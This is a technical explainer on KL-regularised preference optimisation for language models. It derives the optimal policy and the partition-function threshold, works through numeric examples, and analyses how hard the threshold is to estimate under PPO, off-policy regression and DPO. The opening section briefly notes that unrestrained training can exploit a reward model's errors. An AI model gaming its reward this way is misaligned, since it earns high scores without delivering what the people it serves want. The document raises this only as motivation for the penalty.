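# Optimal per-sample thresholds in KL-regularised preference optimisation and the partition-function baseline

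## The objective, its solution and the threshold for each response

KL-regularised preference optimisation tunes a language model towards outputs that people or an automatic judge rate highly, while keeping it close to the original model. Given a prompt x, a language model produces a complete response y. It picks each word at random from a distribution that it computes, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, call this distribution a policy.

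Training usually starts from a policy that already produces fluent text. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of responses, fit a second model that assigns a score, called the reward r(x,y), to any response, and adjust the policy so that its responses get high rewards. The reward can also come from a program, such as one that runs code against test cases.

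RLHF and many of its simpler successors share one objective, which has a short, exact solution. The solution gives a reward cut-off for each prompt. Responses above the cut-off become more probable than they were before training, and those below it become less probable. However, computing the cut-off requires a sum over every response the model could write.

### The reward, the reference policy and the penalty

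Maximising the reward alone gives a bad language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best. This collapse would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly and a training algorithm that tried every response, because any probability on a worse response lowers the expected reward. They list tasks from translation to code generation in which researchers saw the symptoms, which are less fluent and less varied text.

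Real rewards are also faulty, because a learned reward is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the standard worry that, without some restraint, training can end in narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

The usual remedy for both problems is a penalty for moving away from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref, which is typically the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

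KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here E_{y∼π} means the average over responses drawn from π. The quantity inside the brackets is the log ratio: positive for a response that π makes more likely than π_ref does, negative for one that it makes less likely. The average is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that the reference rules out altogether. The objective for one prompt is then

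J(π) = E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The positive weight β sets how much reward it takes to justify one unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. These values mean little without the scale of the reward, since doubling both β and every reward does not change the best policy.

Training averages J over many prompts. The theory assumes the policy can take any distribution on each prompt, so the problem can be solved one prompt at a time. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts and can only approximate this solution.

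### Deriving the optimal policy

The derivation that Rafailov and colleagues give needs nothing beyond rules for logarithms and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Put the penalty inside the average:

J(π) = E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) − β log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm too:

J(π) = −β E_{y∼π} [ log ( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

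This looks almost like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the inner denominator. The denominator is not a probability distribution, though, because its values do not sum to one. They sum to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

which is the partition function. Read another way, Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

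The division leaves a term β log Z(x) behind, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy, so π* is the unique maximiser. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches the same result in an equally short proof, also without calculus. The only condition is that Z(x) is finite, which always holds when the rewards have an upper limit.

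Calculus gives a second view of the same fact. *Learning When to Think* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero:

r(x,y) − β ( log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log ratio equals β − λ for every response, because neither β nor λ depends on y. This common value is the threshold. If the values differed between responses, moving a small amount of probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise the objective.

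Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, π* as the posterior and Z(x) as the normalising constant.

### The rule

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the identity on which everything else in this subject rests:

r(x,y) − V*(x) = β log ( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where V*(x) = β log Z(x)

Because β is positive, the two sides have the same sign. The optimal policy therefore gives a response more probability than the reference does exactly when r(x,y) is above the threshold V*(x), less when it is below, and the same when the two are equal. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in this form and calls the threshold an oracle baseline. It is also called the soft value or optimal value. The threshold varies between prompts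 but is the same for all responses to a given prompt.

The distance between a response's reward and the threshold determines how much the response's probability changes. If the reward is β above the threshold, the probability is multiplied by e ≈ 2.72, and if it is β below, the probability is divided by the same factor.

Equivalently, without the logarithm, a response gains probability if its exp(r/β) exceeds the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Exponentiation gives high rewards more weight in this average, so the reward threshold is above the reference policy's mean reward.

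The sum Z(x) includes the response being judged, so raising that response's reward also raises its threshold, V*(x). The derivative of V*(x) with respect to r(x,y) is π*(y|x), so a small increase in the reward raises the threshold by only that fraction of the increase. The fraction is below one as long as the reference allows any other response, so a higher reward always increases the difference r(x,y) − V*(x).

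### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy's mean reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. At β = 1 the partition function is 0.5 + 0.3e + 0.2e² ≈ 2.793, and the threshold, which is β times its logarithm, is about 1.03. At β = 10 the same calculation gives about 0.73.

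| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.465 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.308 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.227 |

Response B has a reward of 1, well above the mean, yet at β = 1 its probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292. With this light penalty, the optimal policy shifts so much probability to C that B loses some as well as A. With the heavy penalty at β = 10, the distribution barely changes, the threshold drops almost to the mean, and B's probability rises.

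The switch happens where the threshold equals 1. With u = exp(1/β), this condition is 0.2u² − 0.7u + 0.5 = 0. The solution u = 1 would need an infinite β, while u = 2.5 gives β = 1/log 2.5 ≈ 1.09. B loses probability when β is below this value and gains probability when β is above it, although its reward and reference probability stay the same. The reward of a middling response and the mean reward are therefore not enough to determine whether that response should become more likely.

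At β = 1, the reference policy has an objective value of 0.7, which is its mean reward with no penalty. A policy that puts all its probability on C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61, so its objective value is 0.39, lower than the reference policy's. The optimal policy has a mean reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for an objective value of 1.03.

### Where the threshold lies

The final figure of 1.03 equals the threshold, V*(x), because the threshold is also the highest value of the objective that any policy can attain. This follows from the last line of the derivation, J(π) = V*(x) − β KL(π‖π*), which also shows that every other policy falls short of this value by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

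Putting π_ref into the identity gives a lower bound. The reference pays no penalty, so its objective value is its mean reward, and V*(x) cannot be smaller than that. The gap is β KL(π_ref‖π*), which is zero only when all the responses that the reference can produce have the same reward. An upper bound comes from the definition of Z(x), since an average of exp(r/β) cannot exceed its largest value:

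mean reward under π_ref ≤ V*(x) ≤ maximum reward

If the rewards differ, both inequalities are strict, so for any β the best response to a prompt gains probability and the worst loses it.

Between these limits the threshold moves with β, and in one direction only. For any fixed policy a larger β means an equal or larger penalty, so the best attainable value cannot go up. As β grows, an expansion of the exponential and the logarithm gives

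V*(x) ≈ mean reward + (variance of the reward under π_ref) / (2β)

and the threshold tends to the mean. In the example the variance is 0.61, so at β = 10 the approximation is 0.7305, against an exact value of 0.7309. The formula also shows why two prompts with the same mean reward can have different thresholds: the prompt with the more variable rewards has the higher one.

As β shrinks, the threshold tends to the maximum reward. Keeping only the best-scoring responses in the sum Z(x) gives the lower bound V*(x) ≥ maximum reward − β log(1/q), where q is the total reference probability of those responses. The second term vanishes as β goes to zero. In the three-response example, the threshold at β = 0.1 is already 1.84, and C takes more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the optimal policy concentrates on the best responses among those that the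 reference supports. The same book warns that the probability of a whole sequence of words can be astronomically small. The threshold can therefore be far from its limit even when β looks small. If q is e^(−100), for example, then at β = 0.1 the bound lies 10 units below the maximum reward, which is no constraint for rewards between 0 and 1.

Adding a constant c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt multiplies Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β) and so raises the threshold by c(x). The difference between each reward and the threshold stays the same, and so does the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Another of their lemmas concerns data in which people choose between two responses to one prompt. The standard model of such choices depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the data cannot determine the constant either. The raw score of a response, say 3.2,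 therefore does not indicate whether the response should become more likely. If someone shifted all the scores for one prompt but kept the cut-off fixed, the same responses could fall on different sides of it.

### Rewards of zero or one

In many tasks the reward only records success or failure: the program passes its tests or it does not. Let p be the probability that the reference policy succeeds on a given prompt. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, observe that Z(x) depends on the responses only through the distribution of their rewards under the reference policy. With rewards of 0 and 1 that distribution has two points, so Z(x) = (1 − p) + p exp(1/β), and

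V*(x) = β log ( 1 + p ( exp(1/β) − 1 ) )

For p strictly between 0 and 1 this lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every success is then above the threshold and every failure below it. Any other number in that interval would sort the responses equally well, and so the exact value of V*(x) affects only how far each probability should move. Those distances vary a great deal, as the values at β = 1 show:

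| Success rate p of the reference | Threshold | Factor on each success | Factor on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.620 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.994 | 1.01 | 0.37 |

On a hard prompt, the optimal policy greatly increases the probability of a rare success and barely changes that of a failure. On an easy prompt, the large change is a decrease in the probability of a rare failure. In every row, the ratio of a success's probability to a failure's is exp(1/β) times its value under the reference. The threshold only determines how much of that factor comes from raising successes and how much from lowering failures. When p is 0 or 1, all responses have the same reward, so the optimal policy is the reference.

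The effect is large when β is small. At β = 0.1, a prompt that the reference policy solves 1 per cent of the time has a threshold of 0.54, and the optimal policy solves it 99.6 per cent of the time. As β goes to zero, the probability of failure goes to zero and the successful responses keep their relative probabilities, so the optimal policy approaches the reference policy filtered for success. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of target for hard requirements, such as a dialogue system that must never swear.

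### The rule and the direction of a training step

The threshold rule compares two fixed distributions, the optimum and the reference. During training there is a third, the current policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and the rule alone does not determine which way its probabilities should move next. That depends on the residual:

δ(x,y) = r(x,y) − V*(x) − β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

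The last term, β times the log ratio of the policy in training, is the implicit reward. This is the reward, measured from the threshold, for which π_θ would already be optimal. Substituting the identity for r − V* reduces the residual to β log(π*/π_θ). The residual is positive when π_θ gives a response less probability than π* does, negative when it gives more, and zero for every response at the optimum.

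If training at β = 1 has moved the policy's probabilities for the same three responses to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60, the residuals are about +0.18 for A, +0.16 for B and −0.13 for C. All three signs are the opposite of what the threshold rule suggests. C is far above the threshold, but its probability has overshot the optimum of 0.529 and should now fall, while the probabilities of A and B, both below the threshold, should rise a little. The residual is guaranteed to agree in sign with the rule at the start of training, when π_θ equals π_ref and the implicit reward is zero. Bai and colleagues' description of the rule as governing the "optimal policy update" therefore fits only the start of training.

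A natural way to train is to drive the residuals to zero by least squares. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write the loss as

L(π_θ, V) = ½ E [ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

Matrenok and colleagues derive the same regression, up to a constant factor, with V*(x) in place of V(x). Several other methods use this loss or a similar one and differ mainly in their choice of V(x). The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −β times the average product of the residual and ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x). A small gradient-descent step on a single response therefore raises its probability if the residual is positive and lowers it if the residual is negative, in proportion to the residual's size. In a batch, the responses all affect the same parameters, so the combined update can lower the probability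 of a response with a positive residual or raise that of one with a negative residual.

This loss can be averaged over responses from any source, including a stored dataset from another model, because the residual at the optimum is zero for each response. Richemond and colleagues prove that the pair (π*, V*) is the only solution, even when V is also unknown, provided that the data cover exactly the responses that the reference can produce. If the residuals are zero, the policy must have the form π_ref exp((r − V)/β), and only one value of V makes its probabilities sum to one.

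No finite dataset of language-model responses comes close to meeting that condition. With one response per prompt, the loss alone does not determine the policy, because setting V(x) to that response's reward makes the loss zero even if the policy stays at the reference. Any progress from such data must come from regularities across prompts or from outside knowledge of V*(x).

### Where the quantity comes from

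This mathematics predates language models. In statistical physics, π* is a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and the negative logarithm of the partition function is a free energy. Dymetman's historical note describes how Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen independently derived the same exponential form in control theory in the 2000s, for problems with KL-type control costs. It also covers Brian Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which is the special case of a uniform reference.

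In robotics and policy search, policy updates often discarded information that the system had already gathered, and learning then converged too early on poor solutions. To address this, *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mulling and Altun, 2010) bounded the information lost in each update and obtained an exact update step. Its method limits the KL divergence, whereas the language-model objective penalises it, but the two are closely related because the multiplier that enforces the limit plays the same role as β.

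The threshold took its present form in soft reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises reward minus a KL penalty, or reward plus an entropy bonus, and a smooth maximum over actions replaces the ordinary one. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) gives the optimal value of a state as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). This is V*(x) when the prompt is the state and the response is the action. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) expresses the optimal policy as an exponentiated advantage, where the advantage is r − V*, the amount by which an action's reward exceeds the value of its state.

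The squared residual has a forerunner in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which trains a policy and a value function together by minimising a squared "soft consistency" error along sequences of new and stored experience. The paper warns that this loss is biased in environments whose responses are random. That matters little for text generation, where adding a given word to a given text always gives the same result.

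According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results. Rafailov and colleagues do connect their derivation to them, describing its normalising term as the soft value function of the reference policy.

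## Why the threshold is hard to compute and when an error in it matters

A language model writes a response as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible responses of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text. The exact sum Z(x) has a term for each response, and computing each term requires a probability from the reference policy and a score from the reward model. A computer evaluating 10^18 terms per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 of them.

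A sum with a very large number of terms can still have an exact answer that is easy to compute. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the example of the one-dimensional Ising model, a ring of N magnets that each point up or down. Its partition function has 2^N terms, but the energy is a sum of contributions from single magnets and neighbouring pairs, so the partition function reduces to λ₁^N + λ₂^N, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix. Language models lack this structure because a reward model scores the response as a whole and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it.

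### Estimating the threshold from samples

Because Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, the sum over responses can be replaced by a sum over reward values. Matrenok and colleagues group the responses by reward and obtain

Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) exp(r/β)

where P_ref(r|x) is the probability that a response from the reference policy has reward r. Statisticians know this expression as the moment generating function of the reward, evaluated at 1/β. If the distribution is known, Z(x) often has a simple formula, and QRPO, the method that Matrenok and colleagues propose, changes the reward to make this so. Otherwise one can draw n responses from the reference policy, score them, and compute

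V̂(x) = β log ( (1/n) Σ_i exp(r_i/β) )

The average inside the logarithm, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z(x), but *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that taking the logarithm introduces a bias. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so V̂(x) is too low on average unless all the rewards are equal. In the earlier example with three responses, V* is 1.03 at β = 1. With one sample, V̂ = r₁, so its average is the mean reward, 0.70. With two samples, the average is 0.84.

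When n is large, a series expansion gives the size of both errors:

bias ≈ −βρ/(2n), standard deviation ≈ β √(ρ/n)

Here ρ is the relative variance of one sample, the variance of exp(r/β) divided by Z². It also measures how well the reference policy covers the optimal one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the sum of π*²/π_ref over all responses, which equals 1 + ρ.

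The estimate has another fault: an average cannot exceed its largest term, so V̂ can never exceed the best reward in the sample. Nor can it fall far below that reward:

max r_i − β log n ≤ V̂(x) ≤ max r_i

With 8 samples and β = 0.1, the two limits on the estimate are only 0.21 apart. At small β, the estimate is therefore close to the highest sampled reward. If the true threshold is higher than every sampled reward, the estimate must be too low.

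### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose that the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that β = 0.1. Multiplying the normal density by exp(10r) gives an exponent of

10r − r²/2 = 50 − (r − 10)²/2

so Z = e^50 and V* = 0.1 × 50 = 5. The threshold is 5 standard deviations above the mean. The contributions to Z form a bell curve centred on 10, which is also the reward distribution of the optimal policy. Under the reference policy, about 1 response in 3.5 million has a reward above 5, and about 1 in 10^23 has a reward above 10. The best of 1,000 samples averages 3.2, so an estimate from 1,000 samples will almost always be far below 5.

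Matrenok and colleagues use this case to argue that direct estimation is intractable. They put the requirement at about 10^40 samples per prompt, a figure that they write in an appendix as e^100. In fact e^100 is about 3 × 10^43, so 10^40 is a loose rounding. The exponent comes from the relative variance, which for normal rewards with standard deviation σ is

ρ = exp(σ²/β²) − 1

When n = ρ, the standard deviation of Ẑ is as large as Z, so by this measure even e^100 samples would give only a crude estimate.

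However, variance overstates how many samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a result about importance sampling, which estimates a quantity under one distribution from samples of another. Under a condition that often holds, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions. Here KL(π*‖π_ref) is 50, so the number is about e^50, or 5 × 10^21. The theorem leaves a margin on the order of 10 in the exponent, so this count could be off by several powers of ten.

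The two counts differ because the variance depends on the average of exp(2r/β), which is dominated by rewards near 20. Sampling can give a good estimate of Z without producing such a reward. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that, in general, the exponential of the KL divergence is at most 1 + ρ, and that 1 + ρ can exceed it by any amount. Both counts are far too large to be practical. Even bringing V̂ within 1 of the true threshold takes on the order of a billion samples, by a rough calculation from the normal tail.

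The failure may not be visible in the sample. A common check is to compute an error bar from the sampled weights, here exp(r_i/β), and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is likely to pass at or before a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. They suggest treating the sample as adequate when the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, falls below a level such as 0.01. In the normal example, the two best of 1,000 rewards typically differ by about 0.3, which makes the top weight 20 times the next, so the sample would clearly fail. They acknowledge that this test can also mislead when most of Z comes from a response so rare that no sample has included it.

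### How much depends on the tail and on β

The enormous numbers arise only when β is small relative to the spread of rewards and the tail of the reward distribution continues far beyond anything a sample would contain. At β = 1, with the same normal rewards, ρ is 1.7, and fewer than 200 samples bring the standard error of Ẑ down to 10 per cent. The example with β = 0.1 also implies an unusually large change in the policy. Its KL divergence is 50, whereas Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with KL targets between 3 and 12. For normal rewards, a divergence of 12 corresponds to β = 0.2σ and a count of e^12, or about 160,000 samples. Drawing that many for every prompt in a training set would still take a lot of computation, but vastly less than drawing 10^40.

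Normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, but a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum, as Aminian and colleagues note. Cutting the normal distribution off at 4 removes only about 1 response in 32,000, yet it lowers V* from 5 to 2.9 and ρ from 3 × 10^43 to about 18,000. The two distributions would be hard to tell apart from a sample of 1,000 responses, which has only a 3 per cent chance of containing a reward above 4. The threshold at small β therefore depends on rewards that such a sample would probably miss.

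Matrenok and colleagues go too far in saying that any distribution with an infinite right tail behaves like a normal distribution or worse, since an infinite tail can thin out faster than a normal one. Their argument holds for heavier tails, and they report right tails in their experiments.

For rewards between 0 and 1, ρ is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), which is close to exp(1/β)/4 when β is small. This limit is about 5,500 at β = 0.1 and 7 × 10^42 at β = 0.01, so bounding the reward helps only if β is not too small relative to the reward's range. The worst case is a reward of 0 or 1 with a success rate near exp(−1/β). More frequent successes make ρ much smaller, because at success rate p it is at most (1 − p)/p for any β. If the reference model solves a prompt 10 per cent of the time, 900 samples are enough for a 10 per cent standard error in Ẑ. This is why A*-PO, the method of Brantley and colleagues,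 can estimate thresholds for mathematics problems from samples.

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, show how much a better estimator of Z could help. If the ratio π*/π_ref has a fixed upper bound, about 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate Z to within a factor of 1 ± ε. If only the KL divergence is bounded, the number can grow exponentially with that divergence divided by ε. They also prove that, for some distributions, no estimator that uses the sampled weights can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor. Drawing a response from approximately the optimal policy is easier than estimating Z, and when the ratio is bounded, the number of samples needed grows only with log(1/ε).

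Moving the policy in stages also reduces the sampling needed. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds of training with weight β, each taking the previous round's optimal policy as its new reference, end at the same policy as a single round with weight β/N. In the normal example, ten rounds at β = 1 replace one at β = 0.1. Each round raises the mean reward by 1 and has a ρ of 1.7. The product of the ten partition functions is e^50, the value that direct sampling could not reach. The reduction in sampling depends on training each intermediate policy accurately enough to sample from it.

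### On-policy training, where the threshold cancels

Some methods never need Z at all. Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the current policy π_θ and adjust θ in the direction that increases the objective. They rely on a short identity. Since π_θ ∇_θ log π_θ equals ∇_θ π_θ, and the probabilities always sum to one,

E_{y∼π_θ} [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ] = Σ_y ∇_θ π_θ(y|x) = ∇_θ 1 = 0

Differentiating the KL-regularised objective J, and using this identity to drop one term, gives

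∇_θ J = E_{y∼π_θ} [ ( r(x,y) − β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ]

Computing the penalised reward, the expression in the inner brackets, for a sampled response requires one reward and two log probabilities, but not Z(x). This is because V*(x) in the formula J(π_θ) = V*(x) − β KL(π_θ‖π*) does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. RLHF systems have typically optimised the penalised reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as Rafailov and colleagues describe. PPO follows the gradient only approximately, because it reuses each batch of responses for several updates and limits how much each update can change the policy, but it does not need Z(x) either.

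The identity also allows a method to subtract any function b(x) of the prompt from the penalised reward, because b(x) times zero is zero. This function, called a baseline in reinforcement learning, is meant to reduce the noise in a gradient estimated from a finite sample, and an error in it does not change the expected gradient. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the current policy's average penalised reward. This is an ordinary average over responses that the policy produces, so it is far easier to estimate than V* at small β.

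The threshold can also serve as such a baseline. With b(x) = V*(x), the bracket becomes the residual δ(x,y). The squared-residual loss of the previous section therefore has the gradient −β ∇_θ J when we average it over fresh samples from π_θ and do not differentiate through the sampling. This also holds for any other V(x) in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues remark that the gradient could have high variance without the normalising term. They note that earlier work subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which is in effect a single-sample estimate of this term. Such an estimate can be far from V*, but with on-policy sampling the error affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

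Whether V* is a good baseline depends on the stage of training. At the optimum, every response has a penalised reward of V*, so subtracting V* removes the noise. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref and the penalised reward is the plain reward. In the normal example, using V* = 5 as the baseline then leaves a mean squared value of 26, against 1 for the mean reward, 0. The mean is not quite the best choice either. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the constant baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate, which is an average of rewards weighted by the squared size of ∇_θ log π_θ. Under simplifying assumptions about the gradients of individual tokens, *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) reduces this to an average that gives longer responses more weight.

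### Off-policy training, where an error changes the solution

When the responses come from another distribution μ, such as a stored dataset, the average of ∇_θ log π_θ under μ is generally not zero, so subtracting the wrong function of the prompt changes the expected gradient. Richemond and colleagues therefore stress that the value subtracted in their loss is "not simply a baseline". Bai and colleagues call V* an oracle baseline, and they too mean a value that determines where training ends up.

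The effect on the solution follows from the squared-residual loss. Let V(x) = V*(x) + e, where e is the error. Since r − V* equals β log(π*/π_ref), the residual that the loss squares becomes

r − V − β log(π/π_ref) = −e − β log(π/π*)

These residuals cannot all be zero, because the probabilities would then sum to exp(−e/β) rather than one. Minimising the loss with a Lagrange multiplier for the sum of the probabilities gives

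log ( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) = −e/β + c π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

where the constant c has the same sign as e and makes the probabilities sum to one. If the data come from the policy itself, π/μ is 1 for every response. The right side is then a single constant, which must be zero, and π equals π* despite the error. For other data, the distortion depends on how often each response appears. A threshold that is too low, the usual direction of the Monte Carlo error, asks for more total probability than exists. The responses that are rare in the data relative to the policy then bear most of the shortfall, because misfitting them costs the loss least.

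In the three-response example at β = 1, take the data from the reference policy and use the mean reward of 0.7 in place of V* = 1.03:

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Off-policy fit with V = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.322 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.453 |

The fit gives C, the best response, too little probability. It also raises B's probability above the reference value, whereas the optimal policy lowers it. With on-policy samples, the same error in V would not have changed the optimum. Richemond and colleagues bound this kind of distortion in terms of the error in V and the ratio π/μ.

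The loss divides any error in the threshold by β, so at β = 0.1 a threshold that is too high by 0.23 divides every target probability by 10. The error in V̂ is smaller than the relative error in Ẑ by a factor of β, but the division by β in the loss cancels this reduction, so taking the logarithm of Ẑ does not reduce the accuracy needed in Ẑ. In the normal example, a billion samples bring V̂ within 1 of the threshold, but at this β an error of 1 still makes the target probabilities wrong by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

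Multiplying each off-policy sample's contribution to the policy gradient by the importance weight π_θ/μ restores the cancellation. The weighted average under μ equals the plain average under π_θ, so any b(x) drops out again. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate in this case. That baseline depends on both the importance weights and the sizes of the gradients.

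The weights are difficult to use because the ratio for a whole response can grow or shrink exponentially with its length, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes. If the two policies differ by 5 per cent on each of 500 tokens, all in the same direction, the ratio is about 4 × 10^10. Practitioners therefore often clip large ratios, but the baseline then no longer cancels. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that, in its own clipped method, a negative baseline discourages the policy from moving far above the distribution that produced the data, much like a soft KL penalty, while a positive one makes the policy more deterministic.

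## Direct Preference Optimisation cancels the threshold with pairs

An error in V*(x) can distort off-policy training only if the loss contains V*(x). This threshold is the same for all responses to a prompt, so subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this cancellation to train on a stored dataset of comparisons without computing Z(x).

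### The Bradley–Terry model

Each record in such a dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The preferred response is y_w, for winner, and the other is y_l, for loser. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives the probability of each choice in terms of the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / ( exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂)) ) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

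Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so the model fixes the reward's unit but not its zero point.

In standard RLHF, developers fit the reward model by maximising the probability of the observed labels under this formula. DPO fits the policy to the labels directly.

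### The loss and its gradient

The identity behind the threshold rule expresses any reward as r(x,y) = V*(x) + β log ( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). For two responses to the same prompt, subtraction gives

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log ( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log ( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

V*(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Putting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the optimal and reference policies alone. DPO then replaces π* with the policy in training and maximises the probability of the labels. With r̂(x,y) = β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) for the implicit reward, the loss is

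L_DPO(θ) = −E [ log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ) ]

The average runs over the dataset. Each pair requires four log probabilities, two from each policy, and no sampling. The gradient is

∇_θ L_DPO = −β E [ σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) ( ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

A descent step moves the parameters along the gradient of the preferred response's log probability minus the gradient of the other's. This difference is scaled by the probability of choosing the wrong response under the current implicit rewards. That probability is one half at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, and shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward rises above the other's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this scaling could make the model degenerate.

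Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting.

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, minimising this loss recovers π*. With a more limited network, the choice of loss affects the result even when data is unlimited. According to *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024), DPO then minimises KL(π*‖π_θ), whereas the original objective minimises KL(π_θ‖π*). DPO's divergence heavily penalises giving too little probability to any response that π* favours, so the fitted policy can spread probability over poor responses that lie between the favoured ones.

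### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, out of all the reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). It is the one whose partition function equals 1:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r̂(x,y)/β ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

The threshold of the implicit reward is β log 1 = 0 on every prompt and at every stage of training, which is why DPO is said to need no baseline. A positive implicit reward therefore means only that training has made a response more likely, and is no evidence that its true reward exceeds V*(x).

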